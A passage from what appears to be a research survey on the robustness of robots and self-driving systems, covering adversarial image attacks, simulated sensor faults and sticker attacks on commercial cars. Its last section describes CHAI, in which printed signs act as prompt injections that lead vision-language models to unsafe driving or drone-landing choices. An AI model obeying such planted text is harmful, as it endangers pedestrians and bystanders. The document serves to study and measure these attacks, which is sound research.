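The researchers attacked two systems. HAMT, a network trained for this task, received 2,349 instructions. MapGPT, which uses a general-purpose language model to choose each move, received 165 instructions with each of two models, Qwen3-VL and GPT-4V. The table covers the trips that succeeded without an attack and shows how many of them failed under each of four kinds of change. The researchers tuned all four by search, with the same limit on trials.

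| Change to the images | HAMT | MapGPT with Qwen3-VL | MapGPT with GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness shift | 7.7% | 48.6% | 55.3% |
| Black patch | 38.7% | 17.8% | 27.4% |
| Random grain | 19.1% | 58.8% | 76.9% |
| Haze pattern (AdvNav) | 49.7% | 66.0% | 87.3% |

The haze pattern cut SPL, the success rate weighted by how direct the route was, from 0.58 to 0.29 for HAMT. For MapGPT it fell from 0.61 to 0.18 with Qwen3-VL and from 0.40 to 0.05 with GPT-4V. Of the simpler changes, a black patch was the most harmful for HAMT, while MapGPT performed fairly well with a patch and badly with grain over the whole image. A test with only one kind of noise could therefore rank either system above the other. GPT-4V dates from 2023, so the highest figure in the table is weak evidence about current models.

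Much of the attack's success comes from the number of attempts. On a subset of the instructions, haze patterns chosen at random without feedback from the robot made HAMT fail on 23.4% of the trips it would otherwise have completed, compared with 47.9% for the full method.

Repeated attempts can also inflate an attack's measured success rate if the policy doesn't always act the same way. If a policy fails on 5% of repeat trips by chance, an attacker who gets 20 attempts at each trip will see at least one failure on 64% of trips, even if the attack does nothing. *ReasonBreak* (2026), which covers attacks on driving models that reason in words, subtracts the deviation that already occurs in unattacked runs and counts an attack as successful only if the extra deviation persists for several steps. The AdvNav success rate has no such correction. This matters more for a language model that may vary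 its answers than for a network that always picks the same move.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, objected that many attacks rely on strange textures that a household robot would rarely see. Their attacker controls only the brightness of the lights and sees the robot's position and heading. One version searches for the worst constant brightness, and the other switches the lights on or off whenever that would turn the robot further from its goal. In 576 simulated trips with two policies, one trained by imitation and the other by imitation and then reinforcement learning, the attacks significantly raised the failure rate.

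Few real attackers could carry out the switching attack. Before each step, it has to run the policy on images of the same scene in both kinds of light to work out what the robot would do in each. The evidence that ordinary lighting matters is also weaker than it looks. In a preliminary test of 200 trips at each of 21 brightness levels, success rates differed by almost ten percentage points between the best and worst levels, with no steady trend. Chance alone could produce a gap that large, unless the policy behaves identically whenever it repeats a trip.

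### Interference with a car's cameras

Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, tested attackers who know even less. They can neither look inside the driving system nor query it, and they can alter only the camera images. The targets were Transfuser and Interfuser, two end-to-end research systems that combine cameras with lidar, in a driving simulator called CARLA. The researchers simulated three kinds of interference:

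- sound waves that disturb a camera's image stabilizer and blur the picture;
- electromagnetic signals that add colored stripes;
- faint digital changes, of at most 4 or 8 brightness levels out of 255, that make object detectors see things that aren't there.

The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that finishes the route but hits two vehicles therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36. The table shows the scores under blur, with the simulator running at 20 frames per second.

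| Frames blurred | Transfuser | Interfuser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Every 11th | 36 | 70 |
| Every 4th | 18 | 26.1 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

With every frame blurred, Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran 3 red lights before getting stuck about two thirds of the way along the route, even though its lidar still worked perfectly. Sahu and colleagues attribute Interfuser's generally smaller drops in performance to its safety controller, which applies fixed rules to the network's output. Without an attack, the same caution led Interfuser to make so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time.

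The smaller differences are hard to interpret because all the tests used the same 1,130-meter route and each score appears to come from a single drive. One collision can lower a score from 100 to 60, and it might also have happened on a second unattacked drive. Under striped interference, Interfuser scored a perfect 100 in three of nine settings, well above its unattacked score, but only 12.6 in another. Stronger interference did not consistently lower the score. Only the most extreme results, such as those under continuous blur, are too large for ordinary variation to explain.

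Sahu and colleagues also built a detector that runs alongside the driving system. It compares the overlapping views of three cameras with each other, and each set of images with the previous set, because interference tends to make them inconsistent. They trained it on 11,210 examples from one route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It correctly labeled every test example as clean or as one of the three attacks. An earlier detector reached 98.1% with about 20 times as many parameters.

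The perfect score is less reassuring than it sounds because the detector was trained on the same three attacks it was tested on, and the attackers did not try to evade it. Two simpler detectors trained only on clean images caught all the blurred images but missed every image with the faint digital changes. This suggests that unfamiliar attacks could be much harder to catch.

The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean examples, but a true false-alarm rate of 1 in 600 could plausibly produce the same result. At 20 checks per second, that rate would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. Sahu and colleagues left the car's response to an alarm, such as stopping safely, to future work.

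### Hostile drivers

An attacker can drive dangerously instead of tampering with the sensors. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Driving in Corner Case* on UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end research systems from 2023. They ran each of 500 segments of recorded traffic twice. In the first run, the system under test drove while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, and the simulator saved the system's path. In the second run, one of the other vehicles followed a path designed to cause trouble, for example by cutting in or braking suddenly.

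The attack chose that path from 32 options proposed by a prediction model trained on real traffic. A path scored higher if a real driver would be more likely to take it and if it would lead to a collision sooner, and lower if the movement was jerkier. This keeps the hostile vehicle's driving roughly normal. The attacker needs no access to the car's software, but must know in advance where the car will go.

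| System | Measure | Normal traffic | Hostile vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Segments completed | 86.7% | 39.8% |
| UniAD | Overall driving score | 0.683 | 0.356 |
| VAD | Segments completed | 80.6% | 40.8% |
| VAD | Overall driving score | 0.615 | 0.340 |

Geng and colleagues attribute the failures to the hostile driving rather than to the quality of the images, which were generated to look like real camera footage, but their own measurements give some reason for doubt. UniAD's object detection score was 18.5 on generated images, compared with 37.9 on real ones. Its detection was therefore impaired both with and without hostile driving, which could make a sudden maneuver much harder to handle. The systems also updated their plans only twice a second, and a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels about 7 meters between updates. The results also don't distinguish collisions that a good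 driver could have avoided from unavoidable ones.

Hostile traffic can also cause collisions even when a driving system perceives its surroundings accurately. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes a vehicle that drives normally most of the time but gradually steers toward the tested car when the two come close. This increased collisions per kilometer across the driving systems tested. One of them, PDM-Lite, follows fixed rules and gets privileged information from the simulator instead of relying on cameras, so better protection against false images wouldn't solve this problem.

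Training on dangerous situations has had mixed results. *CriticalScenes* (2026) trained UniAD on generated near-accidents. In an open-loop test, the average distance between its planned position and the reference path three seconds ahead fell from 16.77 meters to 1.99. In a closed-loop test, its collision rate fell only slightly, from 66.7% to 65.2%. UniAD hit stationary obstacles less often but had slightly more collisions in frontal and side encounters.

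### Would an attacker have this access?

All of these experiments give the attacker some form of access and then measure the damage, so they can't show how hard that access would be to get. In the AdvNav tests, for example, the attacker must change the robot's camera images, read its action probabilities, replay the same trip many times, and know the correct route to tell which moves are wrong. Someone with that much control over a robot's computer could probably send commands straight to the motors. False images make more sense for an attacker who can reach only the camera or its cable, but that attacker would not normally see the action probabilities.

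White-box access is realistic when a robot uses a public network, because anyone can download the parameters. If the network is a company's private one, the attacker would have to steal the parameters, or design perturbations on a substitute network and hope they also work on the real one. Sahu and colleagues added blur and stripes directly to the simulated images, so their tests don't show whether a loudspeaker or transmitter could produce the same effect on a moving car. They also note that interference precise enough to evade their detector would be hard to produce amid ordinary background noise.

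It is also uncertain how much an attack on one network affects the behavior of the whole vehicle. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, criticized earlier studies for testing networks in isolation. They attacked three complete driving systems in CARLA, all from a public competition, without changing the systems' code. Their attacker knows the parameters of the network that processes camera images and can place a printed patch on a road, sign or building. The attacker can't alter the patch afterward or interfere with satellite positioning or lidar.

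Some patches misled the network but did not steer the car off course. Two of the three systems compare the direction of the network's planned path with the direction of the next point on the satellite-guided route. If the two differ too much, the car steers toward the route point instead. A separate controller, which turns the planned path into steering and throttle commands, can also weaken the effect of a false plan. To steer such a car off course, an attacker has to overcome these parts of the system as well as fool the network.

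Attacks that made the car stop often worked across different systems, while steering attacks needed more tailoring to each system. An unwanted stop was therefore easier to cause in these tests, though it can still be dangerous on a fast road. Wong and colleagues knew of no deployed vehicle that uses any of the three systems, so the relative difficulty of the two attacks could differ in a commercial car.

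Published attack results often leave out the information needed to judge such risks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots controlled by large AI models, recommends that researchers report how well the robot works without an attack and how far the attack gets at each stage, from a changed plan to a physical consequence. It also recommends testing whether the attack carries over from simulation to a real machine. Sohail and colleagues did this with their rover. The simulator missed 28 failures and raised only 3 false alarms, so most of its errors made the rover look safer than it was.

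## Sensor faults, poor visibility and wheel slip in simulation

Robots also fail when nobody is attacking them. Researchers study this by simulating the errors that dirt, darkness, a slippery floor or a broken sensor might cause, and counting how many trips still succeed.

### RobustNav, an early benchmark

In *ROBUSTNAV*, Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021) trained policies by reinforcement learning in 60 simulated apartment scenes and tested them in 15 others. In the PointNav task, the robot must stop within 20 centimeters of a given point, and a simulated satellite receiver and compass always give that point's location. In the ObjectNav task, the robot has no location sensor and must find an object, such as a television or a mug, and stop within a meter of it with the object in view. The tests covered 1,100 PointNav trips and 1,095 ObjectNav trips, each limited to 300 actions,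 such as driving 25 centimeters forward or turning 30 degrees.

Seven faults affected the camera, including dirt or droplets on the lens (spatter), a cracked lens and a field of view cut from 79 degrees to 39.5. Four faults affected movement. Constant slip made the robot's moves too long or too short by the same amount throughout a trip, while random slip changed the error at every step. Drift pulled the robot 10 degrees to one side as it drove forward. A failed motor left it unable to turn in one direction for the whole trip.

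The table gives success rates, with SPL in parentheses. For camera faults with adjustable severity, it shows results at the worst of five levels. If the robot had a depth camera, that camera kept working perfectly.

| Fault | PointNav, color only | PointNav, color and depth | ObjectNav, color only | ObjectNav, color and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% (0.83) | 98.5% (0.85) | 31.1% (0.14) | 35.6% (0.17) |
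| Low light | 94.4% (0.75) | 99.5% (0.85) | 10.8% (0.05) | 21.6% (0.10) |
| Motion blur | 95.7% (0.73) | 99.4% (0.85) | 10.6% (0.04) | 20.3% (0.08) |
| Cracked lens | 82.1% (0.64) | 95.7% (0.81) | 7.2% (0.04) | 24.3% (0.13) |
| Poor focus | 75.9% (0.54) | 99.1% (0.86) | 5.0% (0.02) | 19.2% (0.08) |
| Grain | 67.4% (0.49) | 98.7% (0.85) | 9.0% (0.04) | 18.6% (0.08) |
| Narrow view | 42.5% (0.32) | 89.1% (0.74) | 9.8% (0.04) | 9.9% (0.05) |
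| Spatter | 33.6% (0.25) | 98.9% (0.85) | 6.8% (0.03) | 21.1% (0.09) |
| Constant slip | 92.8% (0.78) | 93.4% (0.79) | 31.5% (0.14) | 32.0% (0.15) |
| Random slip | 94.7% (0.77) | 96.7% (0.79) | 30.9% (0.14) | 35.6% (0.16) |
| Drift | 95.7% (0.76) | 93.4% (0.75) | 29.7% (0.14) | 34.1% (0.17) |
| Failed motor | 20.6% (0.18) | 20.6% (0.18) | 4.2% (0.02) | 6.4% (0.04) |

Spatter did the most damage of the camera faults in PointNav. At the third of five severity levels, the color-only policy succeeded on 94.6% of trips with poor focus and 89.2% with grain, but on 38.4% with spatter. Tests on still images would not have predicted that spatter would do more damage than grain. In an image classifier with the same kind of network as the policies' visual component, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 7.8% with grain and to 19.7% with spatter.

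Most camera faults hardly affected PointNav policies that had a depth camera, probably because these policies relied little on the color image. That protection depends on clean depth readings, and real dirt or fog can affect both sensors. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested the winner of a 2020 navigation competition, a system that builds a map as it moves. Spatter did not harm the version with depth in otherwise perfect conditions, but it cut that version's success rate from 65.9% to 41.6% under the competition's own noisy conditions.

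Wheel slip and drift lowered the scores of PointNav policies by at most six points, but the receiver always gave the policies the correct direction to the goal, so they could correct each error on the next step. The experiment therefore tests the physical effect of slipping but not the false odometry it causes.

The failed motor was much worse. The policies had always trained with both turns working, and with the failed motor they succeeded on only about a fifth of PointNav trips. The robot could still have reached many of the goals, because a robot that can only turn right can face 30 degrees to the left by making eleven 30-degree turns.

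Faults generally led to more collisions, and the robots didn't get as close to their goals. ObjectNav policies also often ended the trip too early or carried on when the object was within range. To measure the effect of these errors, the researchers ended each trip automatically as soon as the robot met the conditions for success. This raised the color-only policy's success rate by 7.1 points without faults and by 13.9 points with poor focus and drift combined. Even with automatic stopping, the faulty robot succeeded on only about 18% of trips, compared with 38% for the one without faults.

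### Recovering the lost performance

Chattopadhyay and colleagues then tried to make the color-only PointNav policy more robust. Their simplest method, data augmentation, randomly cropped, shifted and recolored the images during the original training.

They also let each robot take about 166,000 actions to adjust to its fault without any reward. At one action per second, this would take a real robot about 46 hours. During this calibration, the network trains on two tasks whose correct answers are already available, to try to improve its image processing. It predicts which action the robot took between two images, or how far the software has rotated an image. For comparison, they also continued the normal training with rewards for the same number of actions. The simulator can calculate those rewards, but a robot in someone's home usually couldn't.

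| Measure | No fault | Narrow view | Poor focus | Cracked lens | Spatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 42.5% | 75.9% | 82.1% | 33.6% |
| Data augmentation | 98.5% | 71.7% | 81.3% | 88.4% | 23.9% |
| Calibration by guessing actions | 37.3% | 32.9% | 41.0% | 57.9% | 14.2% |
| Calibration by guessing rotation | 94.6% | 50.6% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| Further training with rewards | Not tested | 72.9% | 97.2% | 96.5% | 91.8% |

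Data augmentation helped most with the narrow view, which resembles a cropped image, but hurt performance under spatter. Guessing rotation nearly doubled the success rate under spatter but lowered it with a cracked lens. Guessing actions ruined a policy that had worked almost perfectly. A robot that adjusts itself without a reward therefore needs a way to check that the adjustment helped.

### When a sensor fails partway through a trip

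Sensor faults can also be temporary. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) tested a robot in a simulated maze 10 meters square, with a zone in which one sensor failed. In some tests, the robot's laser readings were wrong by up to several meters inside the zone. In others, its camera image went black there.

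The laser policies used 20 distance readings and the exact distance and direction to the goal. A policy trained with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, succeeded on 83.0% of trips without noise but only 35.2% when the zone measured 7 by 7 meters. With another algorithm, TD3, success fell from 87.2% to 51.4%.

The researchers also trained policies in mazes with a smaller, 3-by-3-meter noisy zone. The table shows the results of 100 trips with each PPO policy.

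| Training | Test | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | No noise | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No noise | Large noisy zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Small noisy zone | No noise | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| Small noisy zone | Large noisy zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

The policy trained without noise often stopped moving when its sensor readings made no sense. The one trained with noise kept driving, so it reached the goal almost twice as often but also crashed about twice as often. Wisniewski and colleagues call the second policy's behavior unacceptable where safety is critical, though it looks better on success rate alone.

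The reward explains much of this. Each step subtracted 1/50 of a point and a trip lasted at most 50 steps, so waiting until time ran out lost 1 point. A crash subtracted another point, and reaching the goal added 1. Suppose that driving on blindly leads either to the goal after 25 steps, scoring 0.5, or to a crash after 10 steps, scoring −1.2. Driving on then has a higher expected score than waiting if its chance of success is above about 12%. If a crash subtracted 10 points, the chance would have to be above 86%.

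Camera failure produced similar behavior. In an obstacle-free maze with a dark zone around the goal, the PPO policy trained without failures reached the goal on 5 of 100 trips, because the robot usually stopped when the image went black. After training with dark zones, the robot drove in circles until it ran into the goal, and succeeded on 75 trips. Driving in circles would be dangerous in a room with furniture.

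DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns to predict how its surroundings will change, did best with a camera in the ordinary maze. A small dark zone cut its success rate from 90.8% to 73.2%. Training with such zones raised its success rate with a dark zone to 80.6%, but lowered its success rate without failures to 86.4%. A version of PPO with memory did worse than plain PPO after the same training, so memory alone wasn't enough to handle the dark zones.

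### Newer navigation systems and faulty depth

Many recent systems combine large vision and language models with a map that the robot builds from its depth readings. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems, including four that use depth, with faulty cameras. When only the color image was faulty, one of them, VLFM, kept on average 94% of its normal success rate, the best result of the seven. But random noise in the depth readings cut its success rate from 50% to 0%, and that of another system, L3MVN, from 50% to 2%.

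RobustNav's finding that a depth camera protects a robot can therefore reverse when the depth camera itself fails. Jiang and colleagues attribute the collapse to distorted maps of the free floor. The same noise reduced the performance of two other systems much less. WMNav, which makes its main decisions from color images, fell from 55% to 49%, and ETPNav fell from 56% to 53%. But ETPNav fell to 37% when parts of the depth image were missing, as can happen with glass or shiny surfaces.

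*Embodied-Navigator* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reported much smaller losses. Its system follows written directions by choosing a pixel in a camera image. Software uses the depth at that pixel to calculate a position on the floor, and a separate controller drives there. In simulation, the system succeeded on 66.2% of trips. Multiplying the depth by a random factor lowered success by 0.9 percentage points when the factor's standard deviation was 0.1, and by 2.8 points when it was 0.2.

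At the higher noise level, a target 3 meters away would typically end up about half a meter too near or too far. The robot can correct such an error at its next decision. The test was also mild because it changed the depth only at the chosen pixel and moved any target that landed inside an obstacle to the nearest free spot. Feng and colleagues warn that severe depth errors or a controller that loses track of its position could do more harm.

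### Robot arms with vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Uni-NaVid, one of the systems that Jiang and colleagues tested, is a model of this kind for navigation, but the largest set of fault tests concerns robot arms. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took simulated tasks that several models had nearly mastered and changed one condition at a time. Its image noise consisted of fog and several kinds of blur.

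| Model | No change | Image noise | Lighting | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 76.7% | 85.8% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 51.4% | 68.2% | 16.8% | 43.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 79.4% | 79.6% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 25.3% | 59.1% | 4.3% | 50.3% |

All four models performed almost equally well under normal conditions, but their success rates differed by more than 50 points under image noise. Moving the camera or the arm often did more harm than blurring the image. A second camera on the arm's wrist made the models considerably more robust to noise and to changes in lighting and camera position. With only the main camera blacked out, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of tasks, but success fell almost to zero when both cameras were blacked out.

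Combined faults also did more damage than their separate effects would suggest, so testing one fault at a time may overestimate robustness. But in RobustNav, adding drift to spatter lowered the color-only PointNav success rate by less than one percentage point.

Newer models have closed much of the gap. The best of the ten original models completed 69.6% of the 10,030 altered tasks in the final LIBERO-Plus benchmark without extra training on varied scenes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer model completed 80.0% of the altered tasks and 96.8% of the unaltered ones. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% and 98.2% for another model. That model completed 96.2% of the altered tasks in which the arm starts in a different position, but across all the altered tasks it still failed almost seven times as often as on the unaltered ones. Part of the difference arises because Fei and colleagues removed the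 altered tasks that all or most of their test models could solve.

### Weather and faulty sensors in driving tests

Many weather tests of driving networks are open-loop. In *RoboDriveVLM*, a 2025 benchmark, UniAD and VAD kept their planned paths fairly close to the recorded ones when sensors were faulty, but did poorly on collisions. For systems of this kind, a relative measure of collisions rose to 908% in extreme weather, while models that use language stayed between 100% and 200%. Such a ratio can exaggerate the danger if collisions are rare to begin with, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% of planned paths would give nearly the same figure.

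Path accuracy and collision rate can also recover by different amounts when a network adapts to bad weather. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested six driving models that adjusted themselves as they processed new images. In the densest simulated fog, the adjustment reversed 57.6% of the loss in path accuracy but only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. In snow, the figures were 26.0% and 19.9%.

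In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests in CARLA with faults in the camera, the lidar or both. The eight camera faults included mud, flare and low light, and the five lidar faults included a blocked sector and false returns from dust.

Many of these faults spoil only part of a sensor's view, so a system that ignores the whole sensor throws away good data. Tao and colleagues trained their network to estimate how reliable each part of each view is. It drove better than the comparison systems in all three groups of tests. The test routes and exact fault strengths were new to the network, but it had trained on the same kinds of fault, so its advantage might be smaller on unfamiliar ones.

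### Are natural changes as harmful as attacks?

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) compared the effects of natural image changes and a computed attack on policies for five Atari games. The natural changes included rotating the screen by 1.4 to 5 degrees, shifting it by one or two pixels, and blurring it slightly. The attack searched for the smallest change to each screen that would make the policy choose a different action.

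The table shows how much of the possible drop in score each change caused. At 0%, the policy scored as well as usual, and at 100% it got the lowest possible score.

| Change | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong | Riverraid | TimePilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed attack | 98.2% | 45.1% | 99.5% | 92.8% | 56.7% |
| Brightness and contrast | 96.6% | 91.3% | 100% | 95.1% | 66.3% |
| Blur | 97.9% | 63.5% | 100% | 94.6% | 58.9% |
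| Rotation | 99.7% | 63.5% | 99.0% | 94.2% | 58.1% |
| Shift | 98.5% | 86.5% | 100% | 93.5% | 62.3% |
| Compression errors | 98.0% | 88.4% | 96.2% | 80.3% | 57.8% |
| Changed perspective | 99.8% | 86.5% | 99.6% | 96.8% | 62.4% |

The natural changes did about as much damage as the attack, and often more in JamesBond. Each figure is an average of ten runs, and the standard errors in TimePilot are 15 to 27 points, so the differences in that game are weak evidence. The attack was designed to make small changes rather than to push the score as low as possible, so a stronger attack might have done more harm.

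Some of the natural changes were large and not random. Korkmaz set their strength separately for each game. In Riverraid, the brightness change multiplied each pixel's value by 2.4 and subtracted 275. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, this would turn everything darker than about 115 black. These results show that an attacker can do great damage without access to the network, but they don't show that ordinary variation in brightness would do the same.

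At the strengths used in the table, the results for BankHeist and Pong don't support Korkmaz's conclusion that adversarially trained policies were also often more fragile than ordinary ones. Two kinds of adversarially trained policy lost at least 80% in every test but one. The exception was a policy trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which lost 0.3% to blur in BankHeist, while the ordinary policy lost 98.3%.

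In tests that varied the strength of the disturbance, brightening the screen by 3.1 to 20 levels almost completely defeated an adversarially trained policy but hardly affected an ordinary one. Training a policy to resist small pixel changes can therefore make it worse at handling a slightly brighter picture, even if it sometimes helps with blur.

There are good reasons to doubt that the main comparison applies to mobile robots. An Atari policy always sees the screen from the same position, so even a two-pixel shift is new to it, whereas a moving robot sees the room from a new angle at every step. In RobustNav, severe motion blur and low light each lowered the color-only PointNav policy's score by less than five points. In the AdvNav tests, a brightness shift harmed one navigation network far less than the haze pattern did. The Atari results are probably more relevant to fixed cameras. The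 robot arms also trained with a main camera in one place and did very badly when it moved, although those movements were much larger than the Atari shifts.

Wisniewski and colleagues found that policies trained with noise crashed more often in clean mazes, and they linked this to Korkmaz's results. But the noise was random rather than designed to fool the network, so the experiment doesn't test whether adversarial training makes a robot fragile.

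### How well simulated faults represent real ones

Simulated dirt and blur can be fairly realistic because they arise at the lens, but weather is harder to imitate. In real fog, contrast fades with distance. If an object 10 meters away keeps 74% of its contrast, one 50 meters away keeps only about 22%. Fog added to an image without distance information reduces contrast equally at every distance, which leaves distant cars too easy to see or nearby ones too hard. Rain and snow also make the road slippery and change how other people drive. Tao and colleagues mention simulators that use physics to add fog and snow to real lidar scans, which addresses part of the problem.

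The few checks on physical robots partly support the simulations. Jiang and colleagues tested two systems in a laboratory. When the image was dark and noisy or frames were missing, the camera-only system failed to reach its goal, while the system with depth input took about twice as many steps as usual. This matches the simulated pattern, but they report only one step count for each condition.

Moving a system from simulation to a real robot can lower its success rate more than many simulated faults do, even without added noise. In *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation*, a camera-only system succeeded on 61% of trips in simulation and 22% in the real world. A system that separates high-level decisions from motor control reached 51% in the real world. Feng and colleagues' system succeeded on 60 of 100 physical trips, close to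 its 66.2% in simulation, although the routes and rules were different.

Researchers choose how common and how severe the faults are in all of these benchmarks, so the results don't measure how often a robot will fail in use. RobustNav's color-only PointNav policy succeeds on about 98.8% of trips without spatter. Its overall success rate would be about 98.2% if spatter affected 1% of trips, and about 66% if it affected half. Crashes in glare and fog provide evidence from real conditions, but there are no matching trips in clear weather for comparison.

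## Attacks on physical vehicles, drones and robots

An attack on a real machine has to work in real lighting, at changing distances and angles, and usually on software that the attacker can't inspect. The faintest perturbations computed in simulation would be lost in printing, so physical attacks tend to use visible changes, such as stickers, signs, projected patterns or tape.

### Stickers on signs and roads

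In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers on a stop sign and made a neural network read it as a speed-limit sign. They designed the stickers to work from many distances and angles, so the effect would last as a car approached. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab misled a Tesla's lane-keeping system with small stickers on the road. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign reader in real driving.

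These demonstrations did not show how many other cars the same tricks would fool, or whether a misread sign would lead to a crash. Ismail (2026) points out in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that a self-driving car can miss a stop sign and still detect cross traffic and brake. Braking prevents a crash only if the car detects the other vehicle in time.

### Published attacks on commercial cars

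In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried published sign attacks on four cars from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The cars were 2023 or 2024 models with a camera that recognizes stop signs, speed-limit signs or both, and a display that shows the driver the result. They tested three sticker methods designed to hide a sign from the camera: Eykholt's RP₂ and two later methods, SIB and FTE.

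The cars' software is secret, so these were black-box attacks. The researchers computed each set of stickers on one of two public networks, then tested it on the cars. With five combinations of car and sign, this gave 30 tests, each repeated three times. The cars recognized the unaltered signs every time. Of the 30 attacks, 28 never worked and two worked in all three runs, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on systems other than the one used to design the stickers.

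Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, which still recognized every altered speed-limit sign. Wang and colleagues reported the weakness to the manufacturer but did not name the model because of an agreement with the companies.

Part of the reason for the low success rate may be that many cars remember signs. The researchers showed each car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars remembered the sign every time, and the fourth never did. To hide a sign from a car with this kind of memory, the stickers have to work during the whole approach, because a single detection is enough for the car to store the sign. Wang and colleagues estimate the chance of this as a product:

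chance of hiding the sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ, where m = d/(vt)

Here d is the distance over which the car could normally detect the sign, v is the car's speed, and t is the time it needs to detect and store a sign. The car therefore gets m chances to notice the sign, and fⱼ is the probability that the stickers hide it on chance j. With five chances and a probability of 50% on each, the attack succeeds 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 3%. A fake sign has to fool the car only once, so with the same numbers it succeeds 1 − 0.5⁵ of the time, or about 97%.

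The table applies this estimate to stop-sign attacks on research networks, using printed stickers outdoors and white-box access.

| Method | Average success per camera frame | Estimated success over the whole approach |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The estimate treats each chance as independent. But the same stickers are on the sign throughout, so if they work at one moment, they may be more likely to work at the next. The true success rates could therefore be higher than those in the table.

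The differences between the cars are more likely to come from their networks than from memory. Stickers may carry over only when the car's network has similar weaknesses to the one used to design them, which fits the finding that each successful method worked with only one of the two public networks. Wang and colleagues also suggest that manufacturers may tune their systems to be more accurate on some types of sign than on others. Neither idea can be confirmed without access to the software. Memory doesn't explain the differences, because the car without it should have been the easiest to fool, but all six attacks on it failed, while the car that was fooled did remember signs.

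The tests could also miss a real danger. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail three times in a row in about a third of such tests. The cars also drove at only 5 miles per hour for safety. At that speed, a car starting 50 meters away has about 22 seconds to detect the sign. At 25 miles per hour it would have less than 5 seconds, so hiding a sign from a car with memory might be easier at normal speeds.

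The researchers tested only hiding attacks on the commercial cars, although their estimates suggest fake signs are a greater threat. When they tried SIB on six research networks it was not designed for, the estimated success rate was 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for making a false one appear. They judged success by what the car displayed to the driver, so the results don't show whether a car would have driven through a junction.

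### Printed words as commands

Some experimental robots use a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and answers in text. Such a model can read words in the robot's surroundings and may follow them as if they were instructions from its operator. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well an attacker could exploit this with a printed sign. The attacker can't see inside the model or tamper with the robot, but knows the instructions written by the robot's designers and can query the same model in advance. A search program looks for wording and colors that work on many images of the same kind of scene.

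The experiments covered three tasks. In the first, a driving system called DriveLM had to use six camera views to choose an action, and an attacker's sign told it to do something unsafe, such as turning while pedestrians were crossing. In the second, a drone had to choose between landing on an empty roof and a crowded one, with the attacker's sign on the crowded roof. In the third, a drone system called CloudTrack had to find a police car, and the attacker put misleading words on an ordinary car.

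The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The driving images were real street photographs and the drone images came from a simulator, and the researchers added the signs to both digitally. InternVL is an openly available model, much smaller than many commercial ones.

| Task | Model | New images, no sign | Images used to design the sign | New images with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
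| Driving | GPT-4o | 2.1% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 33.1% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Drone landing | GPT-4o | 0% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
| Drone landing | InternVL | 21.9% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Tracking | InternVL | 15.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

The signs worked almost as well on GPT-4o with new images as with the original ones, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the camera will see. The evidence for InternVL is weaker, especially in driving, where the model often gave the unsafe answer even without a sign. The 18-point difference on new images is only slightly larger than the reported spread of about 15 points in each result.

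Most of these tests were open-loop, with one decision per set of images. The researchers also ran a closed-loop simulation of the landing task, in which the unsafe roof was covered in debris. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but it went to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs with a sign, even though its height, its viewing angle and the lighting kept changing.

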